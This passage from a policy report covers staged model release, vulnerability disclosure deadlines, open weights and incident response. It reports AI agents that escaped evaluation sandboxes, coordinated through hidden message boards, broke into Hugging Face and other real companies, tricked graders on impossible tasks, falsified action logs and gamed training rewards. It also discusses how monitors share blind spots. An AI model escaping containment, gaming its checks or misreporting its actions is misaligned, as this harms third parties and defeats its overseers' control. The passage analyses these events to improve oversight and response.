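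Waiting does not satisfy any of the conditions in the table. A month without incidents among a few partners is weak evidence that the safeguards work if nobody tried hard to break them. Some waits have other purposes. Anthropic, for example, waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. Governments can also influence the sequence, as when OpenAI began the release of GPT-5.6 with a limited preview at the US government's request.

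A developer can quickly shut down a public service, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 under a US government order. But a partner that has used a model to find a flaw in someone else's product still knows about the flaw after losing access.

The same model can be at several release stages at once, with different safeguards for different users, as in Anthropic's trusted-access tiers. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports a test of these tiers on multi-stage attacks. The public version blocked the first prompt every time, and the version for defenders blocked 46 of 50 attempts. The version for authorized attackers blocked none and completed 34, as many as the model did without safeguards. The model's general release therefore did not give the public all its abilities.

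### Project Glasswing

The largest test of staged release as a security measure began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would release Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners but not to the public. The partners build and maintain software that the internet and other essential services depend on, and they used the model to search their own code for flaws.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of four grades, in the first weeks. Most partners found hundreds each. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged the model's false alarm rate to be lower than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found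 in an earlier version with a weaker Claude model. Mozilla's figure is more useful because it counts flaws that were fixed.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of the partners' code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. They included operators in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors that were poorly represented in the first group. Many maintained code that other organisations rely on.

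In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its tiered scheme for verified security users, placing existing partners in the tier with the fewest restrictions. By then the count of verified flaws found between April and July had reached at least 129,000, more than 33,000 of them serious. Todd notes that these figures come from a survey of only some partners, and that fewer than half of the partners surveyed disclosed how many flaws they had patched. The survey therefore shows that the model is very good at finding flaws, but not how much safer the partners' software became.

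### Why patching became the bottleneck

Better evidence on repairs comes from open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and published the results at each stage. The figures below are as of 22 May 2026.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
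| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Serious flaws disclosed to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The model was usually right that a flaw existed but less reliable about its severity. People checked 1,752 findings and confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real flaws and 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. At the 62.4% rate, the 6,202 findings would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Some of the 530 disclosed flaws were not among the 1,587 confirmed ones, because some maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, had asked to receive unchecked findings.

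Anthropic or an outside security firm has to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, check that no fix exists and write a report. The maintainers then have to design a patch, make sure it breaks nothing else, and release it. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, not counting any still unpatched.

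Companies that repair their own code can move much faster because they do not have to send private reports to volunteers and wait for a response. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws within three weeks of its launch.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of open-source patches. Most maintainers were still early in the 90 days they have to respond, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and the whole system was overloaded. We can test the first reason by comparing the May counts with those from November, but the comparison has to use flaws of every severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) preserves the May counts, and the November counts come from the latest version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

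| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week while Anthropic reported about 149. At 23 a week, clearing the November backlog would take almost four years.

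The real backlog is smaller, since some fixes go unannounced and some reports are mistaken. But the 90-day window no longer explains the shortage of patches. By 20 August, the window had passed for every flaw that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have no known patch. The true share could be somewhat lower, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its counts.

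*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, is harsher. It counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. It is unclear why that figure is so far below the dashboard's 629. The ledger also contains more than 1,600 duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a match with another of the company's own findings, so these don't support VulnCheck's suggestion that other people are finding and fixing the flaws first.

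VulnCheck makes a stronger case when it questions Anthropic's reported accuracy of 94.2%. That rate counts duplicates as correct, along with real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so a maintainer's experience may be much worse than the rate suggests. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the example of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. He received 45 reports. Of the 34 examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and VulnCheck lists the other nine as undecided. One project cannot establish a general error rate, but these reports took up a maintainer's time and had not yet revealed a serious flaw.

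Anthropic has responded with an opt-in service for maintainers. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes OSS Scanner, which periodically scans a project's code for free. By October, the company had more than 29,000 suspected flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. The new service delivers findings sooner because it leaves the checking to maintainers. That suits projects with staff to spare but does not relieve the shortage of people. On the same day, Anthropic acknowledged in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (2026) that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

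### How long to keep a flaw secret

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainer, waits for an agreed period and then publishes the details. The wait gives the maintainer time to prepare a patch, and the deadline discourages delay. By convention, the finder publishes after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner.

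Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check a company's claims about what it has found. Anthropic partly solves this by publishing a hash of each finding, a string of characters computed from the details. Outsiders cannot work out the flaw from the hash, but changing even one word of the details would produce a different hash. When Anthropic later publishes the finding, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the details have not changed.

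A 90-day wait makes sense only if attackers are unlikely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Suppose they have a 3% chance of finding a given flaw each month. After three months, 91% of such flaws would still be secret (0.97^3). If better models raise the monthly chance to 30%, 70% would still be secret after one month but only 34% after three.

This is why two important finders shortened their disclosure deadlines in November 2026. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced the change at Project Zero, Google's team for finding previously unknown flaws. From 2 February 2027, the team will publish details of a flaw after 60 days, and from 3 January 2028, after 30 days. It has also dropped the extra 30 days it used to allow users to install a patch. Attackers with AI can compare the old and new code and work out the flaw almost at once, so keeping the description secret no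 longer protects people who have not updated.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets disclosure deadlines of 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others, effective for reports made on or after 1 January 2027. Anthropic will work out other timelines with the vendor where software is hard to update, as in critical infrastructure. It keeps a seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The company says different people are finding the same flaw more often, but gives no rate.

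Project Zero does not vary its deadline by severity. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do, not how likely attackers are to find it. That is true, but maintainers cannot fix everything at once, and Anthropic's shorter deadline for serious flaws gives them a reason to fix those first. Some software companies warned Project Zero that a very strict deadline could push them to fix the flaws it reported before worse ones from other sources. Other companies might give up on meeting the deadline.

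Shorter deadlines could also expose users if patching does not speed up. Every 30 days from May to November, Anthropic sent maintainers about 255 human-checked flaws, and maintainers patched about 97 flaws of all kinds. Under a strict 30-day rule, more than half of the checked flaws would have become public without a known patch, even if every patch had been for a checked flaw. Anthropic has already left some serious reports unpublished after 90 days, and in November it gave those maintainers another 30 days. It also tries to supply a patch or workaround with each report, which will probably help more than the deadline.

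### Whether defenders can finish first

Staged release improves security if defenders finish the important repairs before attackers get comparable capability. Defenders need time to find a flaw, check it, write the patch and get users to install it. Their lead ends as soon as attackers get a similar model, whether by downloading a competing developer's open weights, jailbreaking a public model or stealing a restricted one. The lead can be shorter than planned, as when outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview through a vendor on the day Anthropic announced it.

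The condition applies to each flaw separately, and a programme that misses half its repairs can still be worthwhile. The table assumes that finding and checking a flaw takes 30 days and that the maintainer uses the whole disclosure window. Users have the remaining days to install the patch.

| Lead over attackers | Days left with a 90-day window | Days left with a 30-day window |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None; the patch is 29 days late | 31 |
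| 6 months | 63 | 123 |
| 7 months | 93 | 153 |
| 12 months | 245 | 305 |

In its June announcement, Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. That would give most users enough time to update their browsers, but perhaps not enough for a hospital or water company that can rarely shut down its machines to update them.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones suggest a shorter lead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated on 3 December 2026 that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity, the more relevant figure here, at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka's comparison leaves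 out models that developers reserve for partners, so defenders with early access may have a longer lead than three months.

Mythos Preview's lead was about five months. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and had published its weights by early September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in the Anthropic report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete cyberattacks on its own.

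*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the report's main results. On a test of building full exploits for known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On 100 harder tasks, which required taking complete control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4%, Mythos Preview in 6%, and GLM-5.3's predecessor in none. One researcher also set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

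Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had an interest in showing that its own warnings were right. However, CAISI also assessed GLM-5.3 and found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

The first Glasswing partners therefore had about 150 days. Under the table's assumptions, a 90-day window would leave them a month to install patches. The partners that joined in June had at most about 96 days, so with a full 90-day window their patches would have been more than three weeks late. Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months may still prove right for "many" companies, but attackers need only one such model.

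Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported were probably fixed too late or had still not been fixed. On 8 September, around the time GLM-5.3's weights became public, VulnCheck found only 202 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger. At least some partners, such as Mozilla, did better with their own code, but most have not published enough to show whether they did. The early access was still useful, because without it those 271 Firefox flaws might still have been unfixed when anyone could download GLM-5.3 and use it to look for them.

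VulnCheck tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two so far. Patches may have arrived in time, or attackers may have had easier targets. The count covers only public flaws, so it would miss any attacks that used undisclosed flaws still waiting for a patch.

### Whether staging favours large companies

Early access is a commercial advantage because a large software company can repair its products and advertise their security while a smaller competitor waits. Anthropic chose the partners using a criterion that favours organisations that already have millions of users. In June it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools, so the 200 or so partners were a tiny fraction of that number.

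Choosing partners by how many people depend on their code is defensible, even though it usually favours big companies. Many partners maintain software that everyone else uses, so a small clinic can benefit from a repaired browser without having access to Mythos Preview. If one partner's code runs in 10,000 other organisations, one patch can protect all of them. Giving the model to all 10,000 would add 10,000 possible sources of leaks and much duplicate work.

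That reply applies only to shared code. Early access for Cloudflare does not fix the clinic's custom software or a badly configured server. Attackers may also study the patches faster than the clinic's only technician can install them. The October tiers help somewhat, since regional hospitals, municipal utilities and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can now apply for defensive access.

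Volunteer maintainers may have a stronger complaint than smaller competitors. Their code is widely shared, but they have received much of the extra work without the staff that Cloudflare or Mozilla has. Anthropic offers eligible maintainers six months of free access to Claude and says it agrees on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings. Paying people to check reports and write patches would address the staff shortage more directly.

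### Publishing the weights

Releasing the weights is the last step because the developer cannot reverse it. If someone works out how to strip the safeguards from downloaded weights, the method works on every copy from then on.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to start with an API, which gives them time to change their minds. Z.ai followed a similar sequence. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to trusted partners and offered a service that used it to scan code for flaws. But it published the weights within about three weeks, sooner than even the new 30-day disclosure deadlines would require a patch.

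A developer can also release the weights gradually, at first letting only organisations whose identity it has verified download them. It can have each organisation sign a licence and give each a slightly different copy so that it can trace a leak. Any recipient could still pass the weights on. Meta tried a version of this in February 2023, when it gave its LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. Verified downloads may delay public access to the weights, but a developer should offer them only if it could accept a full public release. It should also sign the files cryptographically so that users can detect tampered copies.

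Before releasing the weights, the developer needs to know how well the safeguards resist removal. It can give a red team the weights, a realistic budget and permission to fine-tune the model, then measure how much dangerous ability the team recovers and at what cost. If removal costs $1,200, the figure Vonk gives for GLM-5.3, the safeguards will stop few serious criminals. Fasano and colleagues did much of their testing without fine-tuning, because simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. For an open model, filtering the training data is more promising than refusal training, at least outside cybersecurity.

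Hosting platforms, the websites where most people download models, can require users to log in and accept conditions, and can take down altered versions. These measures deter casual users, but a determined attacker can get a copy from a file-sharing network, so a platform cannot make up for a bad decision to publish.

### Openness and restriction

Open weights have security benefits. A company can run the model on its own machines without sending details of unrepaired flaws to an outsider. Vonk, who often recommends local models, values that a provider cannot withdraw one, raise its price or quietly change it. This matters to defenders who fail a provider's vetting because of their country or their paperwork. Researchers can also study an open model in ways an API does not allow. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders too.

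The record so far also gives some support to those who oppose restrictions. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) summarises the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that the case for banning open models is weaker because, by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. The lack of known attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but it cannot show that the release was safe, because a month is a short time and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no provider logs that could connect the model to a break-in.

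Those who favour restriction can point out that a developer cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them. If it holds them back for six months, it can still publish them, with more patches in place and more known about how people misuse similar models. In the meantime, defenders without access have to rely on worse tools. The delay does the most harm to the organisations that staged programmes serve least well.

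The case for waiting is strongest for the first open model with a new dangerous ability. After GLM-5.3, another model with the same hacking skill adds little risk, but a clearly better one would start a new race between defenders patching flaws and attackers exploiting them. Developers should therefore compare a planned release with the best open model available and, if theirs is stronger, check how many serious flaws remain unpatched before publishing it. In November 2026, Anthropic's open-source backlog alone had 4,458 reports with no known patch, which is a good reason to delay such a release.

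## Responding to incidents

Testing and staged release miss some problems, so a developer needs a way to limit the harm from an incident. The right first step depends on the kind of incident.

When a user misuses a model, the developer still controls the model and usually knows which account sent the requests, so it can start by closing that account. An intrusion or theft is harder to trace because the outsider may be using an authorized person's login, and the developer has to find out how far the intruder got. The outsiders who reached Claude Mythos Preview in April, for instance, may also have had access to other Anthropic models, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. When a model takes actions nobody authorized, there may be no attacker to lock out, and the developer has to stop the model itself, often many copies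 at once.

The same event can be a different type of incident for each organization involved. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. For OpenAI, this was a case of a model exceeding its authority, while Hugging Face saw an intrusion by an unknown attacker.

### The response cycle and who decides

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gave the first full framework for correcting a frontier model after release. The framework has four phases: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. The table breaks these phases into eight steps, with a suggested decision-maker for each.

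| Step | Work | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | List every running copy, write shutdown procedures, keep a fallback version ready | Senior management |
| Detect | Watch requests, agents' actions and network traffic; accept reports from outsiders | Anyone may raise an alarm |
| Assess | Judge whether the alarm is real and how bad the harm could be | The responder on call, within a time limit |
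| Contain | Pause a run, block an account, cut a network connection | The responder on call, without asking the team that owns the work |
| Investigate | Preserve logs and weights, trace the events, find and tell the victims | An incident leader, with security and alignment staff |
| Repair | Fix the flaw, replace passwords, retrain the model | The teams that own the systems |
| Restore | Test the repair and restart in stages | A safety group or executive outside the team that wants to restart |
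| Learn | Change the rules, publish the findings, repeat the drill | Management and the board, with outside reviewers |

Legal deadlines for telling the authorities run alongside these steps.

One person should be able to stop the work, but restarting it should require more than one. Pausing a test by mistake wastes some computing time, but restarting it too early may let the harm continue. OpenAI had not fully settled who could make these decisions when its agents escaped. Its August 2026 technical report still listed responsibility for pausing activity, isolating systems, notifying victims and approving a restart as something it had to clarify.

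A drill tests the written plan against an invented incident. It can show whether the person on call recognises the problem and can reach someone with authority, whether the shutdown tool stops every copy, and whether customers' software still works on the fallback model. Staff should shut down a test copy during the drill, because talking through the steps won't reveal a broken shutdown tool.

### From a blocked account to deletion

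Developers can respond to an incident with one or more corrections. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists restrictions on users, limits on how often they can send requests, restrictions on features or uses, and shutdown. It adds that developers need thresholds set in advance, along with continuous logging and monitoring, to know when to apply these corrections.

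Suppose users of Model K, the hypothetical coding model, discover a phrasing that makes it write attacks on hospital software. The developer suspends the accounts it has caught, but the phrasing is already circulating. The developer then lowers request limits and switches off the feature that lets the model connect to outside computers. A classifier trained on the new phrasing might be ready within hours, though it will also block some honest engineers. If attackers keep finding variations, the developer can restrict all security work to verified users.

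The next option is rollback, or returning to an earlier version of the model. This helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault. The same jailbreak may work on both, and the earlier version may have faults that the newer one corrected. Rollback may also break customers' products that depend on the newer version's abilities.

Rollback is easier during training, before customers depend on the model. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards. For example, it wrote notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that never mentioned one. Anthropic changed the training tasks and resumed from a version saved before the model learned this behavior.

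Full withdrawal stops the service without destroying the weights, as deletion would. Deleting the weights immediately would usually be a mistake, because investigators may need to run the model again to find out why it misbehaved. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI moved the research model's weights into restricted storage and removed copies from their original locations.

*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) proposes attaching to every release a signed record that sets the rules for monitoring, rollback and expiry in advance. Monitoring software could then automatically disable tools or restore an approved version. The paper supports the design with mathematical proofs and a test of how ten existing models answered 84 prompts, but these provide little evidence of how the design would perform in an emergency.

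The main change since 2023 is that developers now apply such measures to unreleased models. O'Brien and colleagues focused on dangers that emerge after deployment, but the worst incidents disclosed in 2026 involved models that were still in training or testing, or that were running in tests without their usual safeguards. Developers have therefore added pauses in training, quarantine for model weights, and software that can stop an agent before it completes a forbidden action.

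### Why a model is hard to withdraw

A business that has built its customer service or software testing on a model can't replace it quickly, because another model may answer the same instructions differently and the business has to test everything again. O'Brien and colleagues list harm to the company and coordination problems among the disincentives to correcting a model. A developer that withdraws its model may lose customers to a rival whose model has the same fault. Sometimes the developer has no choice, as when the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

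Many developers also sell their models through cloud companies, which run copies in their own data centres. The developer needs a contract requiring the cloud company to shut the model down on request, and a contact there who will answer at night. Finding every copy can be difficult even within one company. OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work with the family of research models involved in the Hugging Face incident by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another version and shut that down too.

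A developer cannot recall open weights, so it responds to an incident with an open model mostly by warning likely victims and helping them protect themselves.

### How OpenAI's agents got out

ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. In July 2026 OpenAI ran it on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be very persistent. OpenAI had turned off the usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep them from reaching the internet or contacting one another. But they could use a shared server that supplied software packages, and they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet through it.

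OpenAI published a detailed chronology, from which these are the main events.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on the shared server asking others for a missing file |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet through the server; an internal team sees some of this activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the ExploitGym agents and their message board; staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
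| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has taken administrator control of the server; they take it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume, using a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network leads staff to stop the tests |
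| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained passwords to several internal services.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes this to software that used language models to pick out related warning signs from large amounts of routine security data. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It also used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions in hours, which it says would usually have taken days.

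OpenAI's first public account was more flattering to the company than the later chronology. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* relays that account: OpenAI's security team discovered the anomalous activity, Hugging Face stopped it on its own systems, and the two teams then got in touch. The later chronology shows that OpenAI's alert came three days after Hugging Face had gone public, and that it concerned an attack on OpenAI itself. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The link between the two incidents became clear on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service.

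On 19 July, staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the alert arrived at 12:03. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took full control of one of the underlying machines. The response then sped up. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and closed 311 storage areas they had used for messages. OpenAI then blocked the test completely and disconnected the research systems from the internet.

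The most serious failures were earlier, in assessment and restoration. OpenAI had signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although an internal team had seen the activity weeks earlier. OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and resumed testing without finding out why agents were attacking the server. The agents were back on the internet within about a day. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, alleges that the attack was foreseeable.

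All three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came on weekends. A drill on a Tuesday morning would not have tested the staff and procedures needed to respond to them.

### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in these tests never took part, and some that found the board declined to join.

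The investigators also looked for the agents' motive. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they worked together to trick the automated scorer into passing them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for answers. This disagreement affects the choice of fix, because if METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' main motive.

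Both accounts point to the impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). Many of the agents already had the answer the test asked for but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

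The two reports are hard to reconcile on whether agents altered the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, where an agent had run a different command from the one shown. OpenAI wrote that none of the manipulation attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The reports may be describing different records. Before relying on a record, an investigator still has to know whether an agent could have altered it.

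METR's investigation had major limitations. OpenAI set the period it covered and could remove non-public information, though METR said the removals did not matter to its conclusions except where its report noted otherwise. The investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable, because there was so much material. METR also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected its judgement calls on drafting and redaction. It took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

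METR's remit did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's network or the company's own response. The investigation was a valuable check on the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI supplied more transcripts after METR pointed out gaps. But nobody independent publicly examined why staff let the test continue on 27 June or restarted it on 7 July. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

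The Decoder reports that METR has since asked for more access, so that outside investigators can run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Interviews seem especially important after this case because agent transcripts don't explain a decision made by the people on call.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company isolated test environments more strictly and started teaching models to stop and report an impossible task. It also required automated monitoring of models' written reasoning, or chain of thought, in all training and tests where models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

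A new rule for severe alerts addresses the error of 27 June. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. Previously, someone had to make the case for stopping. Had the new rule applied on 19 July, the full hour would have ended at 13:03, well before agents read the 956 secrets. OpenAI is also building a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds.

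OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors using lessons from this incident, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well they would work in a different one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

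### The incidents Anthropic found afterwards

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the test environments, had left the connection open.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

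Anthropic later found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. The table compares how long each company took to discover what had happened.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it, and when | Time undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, as seen by the victim | From 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | At most five days |
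| Hugging Face, as seen by OpenAI | From 11 July | OpenAI, on 20 July | Nine days |
| Anthropic's first three | The earliest in April | Anthropic's review, on 23–24 July | About three months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | Anthropic, in August, while collecting transcripts for METR | At least six months |

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day the review began and identified the first three incidents by the next day. It told the affected organisations three days later. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. The public site where Mythos 5 had published its package detected the problem fastest. The site's security systems removed the package after about an hour, too late for the 15 systems.

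Anthropic could have found these incidents much earlier, since the evidence was in its own records and the search took only two days. For most tests, it had been checking only a sample of transcripts after the test finished. Even the July search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which were found only because METR was going to examine them. An outside investigation can therefore be useful before it produces any findings. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

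The speed of the response made Anthropic's first account somewhat less accurate. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had said they believed the targets were simulated. In a later assessment, it withdrew much of that explanation. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were reckless in pursuing their tasks.

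The reruns also weakened the most reassuring part of the July account, that an internal model had stopped its attack. In most reruns the same model continued, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Publishing early was still right, because the victims needed to know and other developers could start checking. But an early report should separate what happened, which investigators can establish fairly quickly from logs, from why the model did it.

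These cases also show that rolling back to an older model can make a particular problem worse. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, the highest rate of any model tested, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic has since built a classifier that blocks an agent's escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. The company asks outside testers to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation and to check that each task is solvable. It also asks them to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if someone has left a connection open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false.

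Monitors can share a weakness with the model they watch. Anthropic's new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too would have classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. If a shared fault defeats every monitor with probability γ, and two monitors otherwise miss independently at rates a and b, Eslamimehr gives the chance that both miss as at most γ + (1 − γ)ab. With a 2% chance of a shared fault and two monitors that each otherwise miss 5% of incidents, the bound is about 2.2%. Adding more monitors of the same kind could never bring it below 2%. A developer gains more from adding a monitor that watches network traffic and does not use the model's explanations.

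Monitoring can also fail because people don't act on correct warnings. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, much as OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym run continue. METR has agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents, with access to employees and to transcripts from before and after the incidents. This access is broader than METR had at OpenAI, but METR had published no findings by early December 2026.

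### Stopping quickly without cutting off the wrong people

How quickly to respond depends on what a false alarm would cost. Suppose an alarm has probability p of being true, delay causes harm H an hour if it is true, and the correction costs honest users C an hour if it is false. The correction is then worthwhile when pH > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p > C/(C + H). The table uses invented figures, with harm of $500,000 an hour, and assumes that each correction would stop all of the harm.

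| Correction | Cost to honest users per hour | Probability needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend one account | $50 | 0.01% |
| Pause an internal test | $5,000 | 1% |
| Switch off one feature | $100,000 | 17% |
| Withdraw the model | $2 million | 80% |

Developers should therefore stop an internal test on slight suspicion. OpenAI's new rule is justified even if most of the pauses prove unnecessary. With a public model, developers should usually try a narrower correction first, unless the possible harm is extreme. If the harm were $50 million an hour, a probability of about 4% would be enough to justify withdrawing the model.

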